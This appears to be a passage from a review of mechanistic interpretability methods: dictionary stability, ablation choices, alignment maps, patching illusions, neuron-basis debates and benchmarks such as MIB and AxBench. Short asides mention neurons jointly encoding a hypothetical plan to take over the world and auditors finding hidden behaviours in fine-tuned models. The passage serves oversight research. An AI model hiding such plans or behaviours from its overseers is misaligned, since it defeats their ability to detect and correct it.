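The most stable type of autoencoder reconstructs the activations worst, so choosing one by stability alone would be a mistake. Gerasimov and colleagues partly avoided this trade-off by pooling the entries of several TopK dictionaries, removing near-duplicates, keeping the entries that reappeared most often, and briefly training the result. The new dictionary had few unstable entries and reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one, but making it requires training several dictionaries first. Other groups have tried tying entries to examples in the data, or training on text that the model itself generated.

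All these fixes make the lists agree, but they can't show that the entries are the ones the model uses, because every run shares the same assumptions and could make the same mistake.

### Dictionaries for networks that learned nothing

A test that can separate good explanations from bad ones should give low scores when there is nothing to explain. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies that had learned nothing because their parameters had been replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

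They then applied a common automated test, in which a language model describes an entry and uses the description to judge whether the right tokens are marked in new text. For the largest Pythia model, entries from the random copies scored about as well as entries from the trained model. For the smallest models, entries from the random copies scored noticeably worse. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that the scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers.

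Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which each token received fresh random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the random copies did so well because a word such as "Dallas" still has the same embedding every time, and the random layers scramble that embedding without erasing it. An autoencoder can then learn an entry for "Dallas", and the description "the word Dallas" will be accurate even though the network didn't learn what the entry describes.

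This may be especially easy in language, because individual words are rare and already have meanings. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each autoencoder entry. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which might mean that they stood for more abstract concepts. This didn't happen in the random copies. The automated scores missed the difference, so the experiment shows a weakness in the scores and doesn't show that autoencoders are faulty. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models.

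Repeating the training with different seeds was a better check than scoring the entries' descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the entries that were stable across seeds disappeared, but entries could still get high description scores. However, agreement between seeds can't prove that the model uses an entry.

### Scores that change with the ablation

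Researchers usually score a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking how much of the behaviour remains. Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that these scores change with the ablation method.

Suppose a head writes 5 to the residual stream on every sentence in the indirect-object task, whichever names appear, and later layers fail unless they receive that value. A researcher proposes a circuit that leaves this head out. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average, which is still 5, so the circuit scores 100%. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, so the later layers fail and the circuit scores 0%.

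Both scores are valid. Zero ablation tests whether the model needs the head to work at all, while mean ablation tests whether the head carries information that varies between sentences. Two researchers could therefore publish different circuits for the same task and both be right about their own question. But if both report the result as "faithfulness" without naming the ablation method, readers may compare numbers that measure different things.

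The choice of sentences to average over matters just as much. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over sentences that repeat a name, a head that only detects the repetition would have looked unnecessary.

Sometimes an ablation is wrong for the network. Corrupted activations were wrong for the tiny transformers on which Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC. Those transformers were compiled from known programs, so this is one of the few cases where researchers could check a circuit against the correct one. In a trained model whose correct circuit is unknown, a researcher who gets two different circuits from two ablations can't easily tell whether one ablation failed or the two measured different things.

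The counts from the XOR network also depend on this choice. Méloux and colleagues deleted everything outside each circuit, and a different set of circuits might have passed under a different ablation.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Interchange interventions look like a stricter test, because the algorithm has to predict what happens after each swap. But the researcher must first decide which part of the activations corresponds to the algorithm's variable. Usually, the researcher uses a function called an alignment map to translate the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between two inputs, and translates the result back. Most researchers use a rotation as the map, which treats the variable as one or a few directions.

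The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be so simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under certain conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, that for any given output, each layer has some activations that would produce it, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.

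This result is possible because a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table if every sentence produces distinct activations. The map can assign each sentence whatever value the algorithm requires, and after a swap it can supply activations that lead to the required output. The map then contains the algorithm's structure, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct.

The proof guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps between Pythia models and an algorithm for the indirect-object task, which stores the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. With a small neural network as the map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random parameters, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible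 map gave near-perfect accuracy before, around and after that step.

Linear maps gave more plausible results. Their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task and approached 100% only at the end of training. But it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that linear maps can also learn some of the task themselves. The same problem came up years earlier with large probes, and Sutter and colleagues point out that nobody settled how powerful a probe should be.

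One reply is that researchers should use only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although such variables exist in small recurrent networks. This makes the restriction reasonable for now, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because researchers who search mostly with linear maps will mostly find variables with linear representations.

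Testing the map on new material may be a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A lookup table would fail this way, but a map that had found the model's own variable for word order should work for any names. Their other experiments also tested the maps on new sentences, but the names overlapped with those in training, so it matters which parts of the test material are new.

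A map that passes this test may not be the only valid one, since *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a given network and algorithm can have several valid maps between them. The paper proposes comparing circuits through compressed versions of their activations instead of through these maps. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not necessarily determine where in the network each variable is located.

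### Patching through a dormant pathway

Restricting the map to single directions doesn't remove the problem either. In 2023 Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described an "interpretability illusion", in which a patch changes the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

An example with two activations shows this. The first activation is 1 when a sentence is about Texas and −1 when it is about California, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 on all ordinary text, but the model answers "Austin" whenever this activation is 1. A Texas sentence therefore has activations (1, 0), and a California sentence has (−1, 0).

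Copying only the first activation from the Texas sentence into the California one has no effect, because no later part of the model uses it, and copying only the second has no effect because it is 0 in both sentences. Now suppose a researcher patches the direction halfway between the two. This replaces the California sentence's sum of the two activations, −1, with the Texas sentence's sum, 1, and leaves their difference at −1. The activations change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model answers "Austin". It looks as if the researcher has found where the model stores the state, although the model uses neither activation to answer ordinary prompts.

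Wu and colleagues, who again included Geiger, replied that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses directions the model normally ignores. According to Méloux and colleagues, the reply argues that the resulting explanation still lets researchers predict and control what the model does under intervention. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute goes away once each side states its goal. That seems right for someone who wants to steer the model. But for someone who wants to know how the model normally gets from Dallas to Austin, the patch gives the wrong answer, and high intervention accuracy does not reveal the error.

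*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model normally uses the second direction for something else. Suppose one activation is −2 for masculine subjects and 2 for feminine ones, and has no effect on the verb. Another is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and the model uses it to choose between "is" and "are". "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1). Patching the halfway direction from the second sentence into the first gives (0, 1), so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The patch makes it look as if grammatical gender controls the number of the verb.

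They report finding such parasite features in pretrained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. So a false explanation can pass the test even under the restriction meant to prevent that.

In the gender example, ordinary sentences reveal the mistake, because the unpatched model correctly continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is". They don't reveal it in the Texas example, where the false explanation predicts the right answer on every ordinary prompt. Patching each activation separately would reveal the problem in both cases. But a researcher searching through thousands of dimensions finds only the combined direction, and would first have to work out which two directions it combines.

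## Are single neurons a readable unit after all?

A researcher looking for a direction has to search a space with thousands of dimensions, and the search may return a different direction each time. Neurons are already parts of the model, so different researchers can study the same one without having to search for it. Researchers gave up this advantage because so many neurons each seemed to respond to unrelated inputs. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for people to understand when it presented its sparse autoencoders.

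In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that the field gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote the 2020 article that presented the best-known polysemantic neuron. His working hypothesis is now that he and others misread the evidence for superposition, and that most neurons in modern models have one main job. If he is right, researchers can study a model's own parts without training a dictionary first.

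### One neuron for cats and cars

The famous neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. It responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which looked like an arbitrary mixture. When Cammarata looked at the images again for a single feature they might share, he saw a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. These cases are better evidence for a V-shape detector than the cats and cars, because people can find something in common between almost any two pictures after the fact. If the neuron detected an arbitrary mixture of cats and cars, there would be no reason to expect it to respond to pool tables.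 But Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature, which is a weaker claim than saying it detects only V shapes.

He explains such neurons by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already responds to, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Under superposition, by contrast, a neuron would respond to unrelated things, so knowing one of them would barely help in predicting the others.

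Cammarata's most impressive evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. He blames the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse. He kept the model size and training data the same but added design changes that other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn. He then judged 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

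He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of room caused arbitrary mixing, the small versions should have mixed more. Instead, he reports, their neurons stood for broader concepts. For example, a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger version had several. This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's messy neurons. The implications for language models are less clear, because language models have to handle a huge number of rare names and facts, and rare features were the ones that shared dimensions in the toy models Elhage and colleagues studied.

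### What the percentages count

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" have a single main job, though many of these also have minor offshoots. About 7% do two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. A classic ReLU neuron is never negative, so it has only one end that matters. Neurons in many current models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, because they multiply two numbers:

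$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is what the MLP reads from the residual stream, $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two lists of input weights, and SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. The neuron adds $a$ times a fixed direction $w$ to the stream. Suppose $g \cdot x$ is 3, which SiLU turns into about 2.9. If $u \cdot x$ is 2, the activation $a$ is about 5.7, and if $u \cdot x$ is −2, it is about −5.7. The neuron pushes the stream along $w$ in the first case and in the opposite direction in the second, and different inputs can trigger each case.

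Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would, because a neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two clean poles. If the clean poles were distributed at random, only 81% of neurons would be clean at both poles.

Cammarata and many of his readers compare the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from 2023. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two are not directly comparable. The older figure comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. The researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, then predict the neuron's activation on every token from the explanation alone. The predictions captured more than half the variance in the real activations for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

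A correct description can fail that test. Suppose a neuron's activations are 10, 2, 2 and 2 on four tokens about the Titanic and 0 on four other tokens. The explanation "the Titanic" predicts one value for the first four tokens and 0 for the rest. It correctly identifies the tokens that activate the neuron, but it explains only 40% of the variance because it misses the difference between 10 and 2. The neuron fails the 2023 test but has one main job by Cammarata's standard. A neuron with two unrelated jobs could pass the 2023 test if the explanation named both, so Cammarata's standard isn't just an easier version of that test.

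Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons to have one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way. The model is the same one tested in 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. Repeating the 2023 test with a current model writing the explanations would show how much the tools contributed.

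### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

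In passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. A description this elaborate can cover many different inputs. He also proposes that when a neuron has two or three meanings, researchers should treat them as a group, since the network may handle them as similar. Recursive generalization further loosens the standard for what counts as a single meaning. It takes two steps to get from "iy" to "do it yourself", and a chain with enough steps could connect almost anything.

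Cammarata concedes part of this in the essay, writing that the share of neurons with one job depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing. He kept a number in because early reviewers felt unanchored without one, but he doesn't think its exact value matters much. He cares more about why things share a neuron. From small samples he examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are considered.

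In some of his examples, anyone can check the link between the things a neuron responds to. One neuron in a frontier model responded mostly to "pr", but also to web addresses in Base64, which encodes text as random-looking letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words. Another neuron responded to the Titanic and to seemingly unrelated text, but those other activations often came just before the word "boat". His tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. These cases are more convincing than the righteous bargain because the link doesn't depend on a clever choice of words.

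Nanda also objects that researchers may be able to make sense of some of what a neuron does, but will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. This objection would hold even if every description were right. In the Hindustan Times example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Neither label would look alarming, even though both were correct.

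Cammarata's answer in the essay is that understanding some parts of a network makes the rest easier to understand. He compares a network to a crossword, where each word filled in constrains the words around it, and suggests that explaining the whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts people worry about. He calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

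Constraints from neighbouring neurons should rule out some wrong labels, but more than one set of labels may still fit, as Méloux and colleagues found with their XOR circuits. Nobody has labelled enough neurons in a large language model to find out whether the same is true there.

### Circuits made of neurons

Other researchers have tested neurons by their effects, which depends less on deciding whether each neuron has a single meaning. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as sparse autoencoder features. They trace circuits using gradients, as attribution patching does. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement.

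They also studied prompts like the Dallas one and found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state. They could change the model's answer by steering those neurons. Lindsey and colleagues needed transcoders to find a similar two-step route, and had to add error terms for whatever the transcoders missed. Neurons require no error terms because together they make up the MLP's output exactly. But a circuit with few neurons isn't necessarily readable, because each neuron could have several other roles on other prompts.

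*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) addresses those other jobs directly. It was published on 10 November as the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. All its authors, including Cammarata, are at Goodfire, so it isn't an independent check. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its MLPs on each token.

For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. The method partly answers Nanda's first objection, because it relies on measured connections as well as on whether two texts seem related. A researcher still has to decide how different two sets of connections must be to count as separate modes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons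 really are polysemantic.

They also removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the mixture-of-experts layers on every pass through the model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. So on ordinary text, neurons mostly affect the model's predictions when they are strongly active, which is also when descriptions fit them best. But an average over ordinary text could hide a large effect on some rare behaviour.

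Next, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested whether a language model could use them to predict the neurons' activations. The model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

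The last result is hard to explain unless the descriptions capture something real about the neurons. But none of these tests is good at detecting omissions. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado could still do well against random text, where tornadoes seldom come up, and could still be used to write text that activated the neuron very strongly. Someone monitoring the model for tornadoes would want to know that the neuron also responds to them.

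In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, used the Jacobian lens to read each neuron's output direction as words, instead of looking at what activates the neuron. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" when its activation is negative. It does this in a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron mixes hacking with the Bible if judged by its inputs, and its automated description doesn't mention John, but its effect on the output is simple.

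They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure measures what a neuron writes, not what its inputs have in common, so it doesn't directly support Cammarata's 90%. The John neuron would count as contributing one concept even if its inputs had nothing else in common, because it writes only one thing. The Jacobian lens also misses some directions, so some neurons may write more than it shows.

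Facts turned out to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change a lot of them before a model got a fact wrong, but these neurons generally stood for related concepts. This suggests that a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable. It also means that labelling one neuron "Texas" would not show where the model stores facts about Texas.

A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that neurons selected by their activating texts and outputs steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neither result requires a neuron to have only one meaning.

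### Training the network again

Researchers could distinguish recursive generalization from superposition by training the same network several times from different random starting parameters and checking whether the same things share a neuron each time. If cat faces and car fronts share a neuron because both are V-shaped, they should tend to share one again when the network is retrained. Under superposition, as Cammarata describes it, the network could have combined its concepts in many almost equally good ways, so cat faces should share a neuron with something different each time.

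The comparison needs a control, because superposition also makes pairs of features more likely to share a neuron if they rarely occur together. A researcher would list the pairs that share a neuron in the first network, match each with a pair that occurs together equally rarely but doesn't share one, and count how often each kind shares a neuron in the later networks. If the original pairs do so much more often than the matched ones, that supports generalization. This test doesn't require anyone to decide whether cats and cars have anything in common, so the result doesn't depend on a loose definition of "one meaning".

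The 90% figure needs a separate check, which could use fake neurons. A researcher would make each fake by combining the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons, then mix the fakes with real neurons before an audit. If the auditors also find one main job for most of the fakes, the 90% reflects their ingenuity more than it reflects how Qwen's neurons work. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline, but a random direction mixes many neurons. A mixture of two is a harder test because it looks much more like the cat-and-car neuron that started the argument.

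## Which methods do best when compared on the same task?

An audit with fake neurons would test one claim about one model. To learn whether neurons are a better unit than dictionary entries, or whether one circuit-finding algorithm beats another, researchers have to test both on the same task and score them the same way. Mueller and colleagues released *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, for this purpose in 2025.

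MIB has a circuit track, where a method has to find the components and connections that matter most for a task, and a variable track, where it has to find where a model stores some intermediate value, such as the carried one in an addition. There are four main tasks:

- indirect-object sentences like the one about John and Mary;
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object that the prompt has just described;
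- grade-school science questions from an existing test called ARC.

Mueller and colleagues chose the indirect-object and arithmetic tasks because researchers had studied them heavily, and the multiple-choice tasks because hardly anyone had studied them. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a small model trained to contain a known circuit.

Every prompt comes with fixed corrupted versions, because teams that chose their own would be testing their methods on different tasks. For example, replacing "John" with a random name turns the indirect-object task into a choice between the right name and one that wasn't in the sentence. Mueller and colleagues also keep a private test set with names and objects that don't appear in the public one.

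### The area under a curve

Larger circuits usually recover more of a model's behaviour, so comparing one circuit from each method would partly compare their sizes. MIB asks for circuits at several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards, and measures the faithfulness of each:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. MIB plots $f$ against circuit size and computes two areas from the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, and lower is better.

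The table shows three invented methods, with $f$ measured at four sizes.

| Method | 0% kept | 10% kept | 50% kept | 100% kept | CPR | CMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.24 |

Joining method A's points with straight lines gives an area of $0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.76$. Method B gets $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.575 + 0.5 \times 0.975$, or about 0.73. A scores higher overall, but B is the better choice for someone who wants a circuit with half the components.

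Method C finds circuits that favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does, perhaps because they leave out components like the negative name movers. Its circuits score as far above 1 as A's score below it, so the two methods tie on CMD, but C does much better on CPR. Mueller and colleagues suggest using CPR to find the components that help with a task, and CMD to explain everything the model does, including what hurts its performance.

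Both scores give little weight to small circuits, which are the ones people can read. For example, the circuit that ACDC found for "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" had about 0.2% of the model's edges. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges take up half the width of the plot. Suppose two methods agree at every size MIB uses except 1%, where one recovers 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their scores would differ by only 0.006, and MIB reports scores to two decimal places.

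This also explains why random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. A method that recovers nothing until it has more than half the edges has a CMD of about $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$.

### Which methods find circuits

The table gives a selection of MIB's CMD scores. The last column, where higher is better, is for the model with a known circuit.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen | Colour questions, Qwen | Easy science, Llama | Known circuit |
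| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| The same, slopes averaged along a path between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| The same, slopes averaged along a path between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Trained mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
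| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

Attribution patching with averaged slopes did best overall, and the version that averages slopes along a path between inputs had the best mean score on both CMD and CPR. The trained mask came close where Mueller and colleagues could run it, but it needed too much memory for the larger models. Methods that choose whole components did badly by CMD, because including a component counts all of its outgoing edges toward the circuit's size. Information flow routes make no interventions and keep an edge if one component's output resembles the next one's input. They did worse than random circuits on a few tasks.

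Exact patching beat attribution patching on GPT-2 but not on Qwen, even though it measures each edge's effect directly and attribution patching only estimates it. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may partly explain the Qwen result. Testing edges one at a time is also a weak way to choose a set of them, because it misses heads that can compensate for each other.

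Mueller and colleagues also compared replacements for ablated activations. Circuits found by substituting activations from corrupted prompts scored higher than circuits found by substituting averages. The researchers note that part of this advantage is an artefact, because MIB also scores every circuit by substituting activations from corrupted prompts.

### Networks with a known answer

CMD and CPR measure how well a circuit reproduces behaviour, and many circuits may do that equally well. In 2024 Gupta and colleagues proposed a stricter test, InterpBench. Researchers write an algorithm, choose which parts of a small transformer should carry out each step, and train the network until swapping activations in those parts has the effects it should have if the network follows the algorithm. They then know which edges belong to the circuit.

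MIB includes one such model for the indirect-object task. A method's score on this model is the probability that it ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge outside the circuit, so guessing scores about 0.5.

The ranking on the model with a known circuit differs a lot from the ranking on trained models. Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 and the worst on the known circuit. The method with the best overall results on trained models tied on the known circuit with information flow routes, which did poorly on trained models. Substituting averages scored 0.78 on the known circuit and substituting activations from corrupted prompts scored 0.73, but on trained models the corrupted prompts gave the higher score.

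Testing methods on one circuit in one model can't show which ranking of them to trust. The rankings may disagree because of the metrics, since a method can put edges in the right order and still choose a poor set at a particular size. The choice of network may also matter. Researchers who force a network to learn an algorithm know the correct circuit, but ordinary training might never produce one so tidy, without the backup heads and opposing heads of GPT-2 small. If they train a network normally, the circuit is realistic, but they don't know the correct answer. A method that fails on a known circuit has at least one clear fault, but success there doesn't show that a method works on normally trained networks, which are a harder and more important test.

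### Which methods find variables

In the variable track, a method selects features meant to store a given variable, and MIB swaps the values of those features between two prompts. For most tasks the score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted output.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a few directions to make the swaps work. The other methods train a mask to choose among ready-made units, which may be SAE entries, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or the ordinary dimensions of the activations. As a baseline, Mueller and colleagues swapped the whole list of activations. The table gives the average accuracy across layers, in percent, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets.

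| Method | Answer position, easy science, Gemma | Answer position, colour questions, Gemma | Carried one, Llama | Country of a city, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 76 (88) | 77 (93) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| Mask over ordinary dimensions | 63 (80) | 63 (84) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Mask over principal components | 64 (81) | 52 (81) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| Mask over SAE entries | 54 (70) | 51 (65) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
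| Whole list | 43 (74) | 44 (77) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |

DAS had the best average on nearly every variable, which is unsurprising because it was the only method that learned its directions from the variable itself. Comparing SAE entries with ordinary dimensions is more informative, because both used the same kind of trained mask. SAE entries did no better overall and often did worse. For answer position in Gemma, even their best layer did worse than swapping everything.

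This does not support Cammarata's claim that neurons are readable. MIB's "ordinary dimensions" include entries of the residual stream, and there is no reason to expect a single entry to mean anything. A mask that keeps hundreds of these dimensions can capture a variable even if none of them is interpretable on its own.

The country column comes from RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024 to test whether a method can change one fact about a thing without changing others. After a method copies Tokyo's country into the model's representation of Paris, the model's output should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. In MIB's version, half the prompts test the fact that should change and half test facts that shouldn't, so a swap that changes everything or nothing gets roughly half of them right. DAS's 58% on countries is therefore only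 a modest success.

### What the 2025 shared task changed

Later in 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to beat MIB's baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods from three teams on circuits and two from one team on variables.

One circuit team averaged the scores that different methods gave each edge. Its best version combined three kinds of attribution patching with a trained mask, and reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2's indirect-object task, compared with 2.30 for the best baseline. Another team noticed that an edge could seem helpful on some samples and harmful on others, so it resampled the training data repeatedly and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. It also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for helpful edges.

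That second approach got some of the best CMD scores, but CMD and CPR disagreed about it on Llama's colour questions. It beat the best of the MIB baselines that choose individual edges on CPR, 1.22 to 1.05, but did much worse than the same baseline on CMD, 0.45 to 0.14. Its circuits probably overshot the full model on these questions, like method C in the invented example. Attribution patching of whole components with averaged slopes, which does poorly on CMD, had the highest CPR on the same questions, at 1.87. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner, because the best method seems to depend on the metric. They did not measure how much computation each method needed, and the teams left many combinations of model and task untested.

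Gains on the variable track were larger. The two new methods added nonlinear functions to DAS, and one of them raised the average on RAVEL's country variable from 58% to 70%. On the variable for the carried 1, it scored 53% and plain DAS scored 54%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough map can find a variable the model doesn't have, as Sutter and colleagues showed with random networks. The more flexible of the two methods did about as well as the simpler one, which is mildly reassuring, but neither came with a test on a random network.

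### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on two more practical tasks, detecting a concept in new text and steering the model to include it in its answers to unrelated instructions. It uses 500 concepts from public lists of SAE labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2 2B and two in Gemma-2 9B. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of which expressed the concept.

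A language model judged each steered answer on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with 2, 1 and 2 points gets $3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5$, and an answer with any zero gets 0. A method that steered perfectly 8% of the time and scored 0 otherwise would average 0.16.

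| Method | Detection (1 is perfect) | Steering (2 is perfect) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE entry chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE entry with its public label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

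Linear probes rank near the top for detection but near the bottom for steering. To see how this can happen, suppose the first of two activations is $t + n$ and the second is $n$, where $t$ is 1 if the text concerns baseball and $n$ is an unrelated quantity. The best probe recovers $t$ by subtracting the second activation from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But baseball adds only (1, 0) to the activations. Steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second activation, so later layers receive the wrong value of $n$. The difference in means, which is the average activations with baseball minus the average without it, gives (1, 0) because $n$ averages out. In AxBench, this method matched probes at detecting concepts and was better at steering.

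Choosing SAE entries with the training examples instead of the public labels raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering, so the labels were a large part of the problem with detection. Wu and colleagues concede that SAEs' poor scores partly reflect the automatic labels, which often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. The task itself may also be partly responsible, since word counts, which use nothing from inside the model, detected concepts almost as well as the best methods.

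Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that better labels do help with steering. They labelled SAE entries in Gemma-2 9B by matching them to tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". After some filtering, they kept the 50 best matches for each forum and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums the SAEs came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though prompting still did better.

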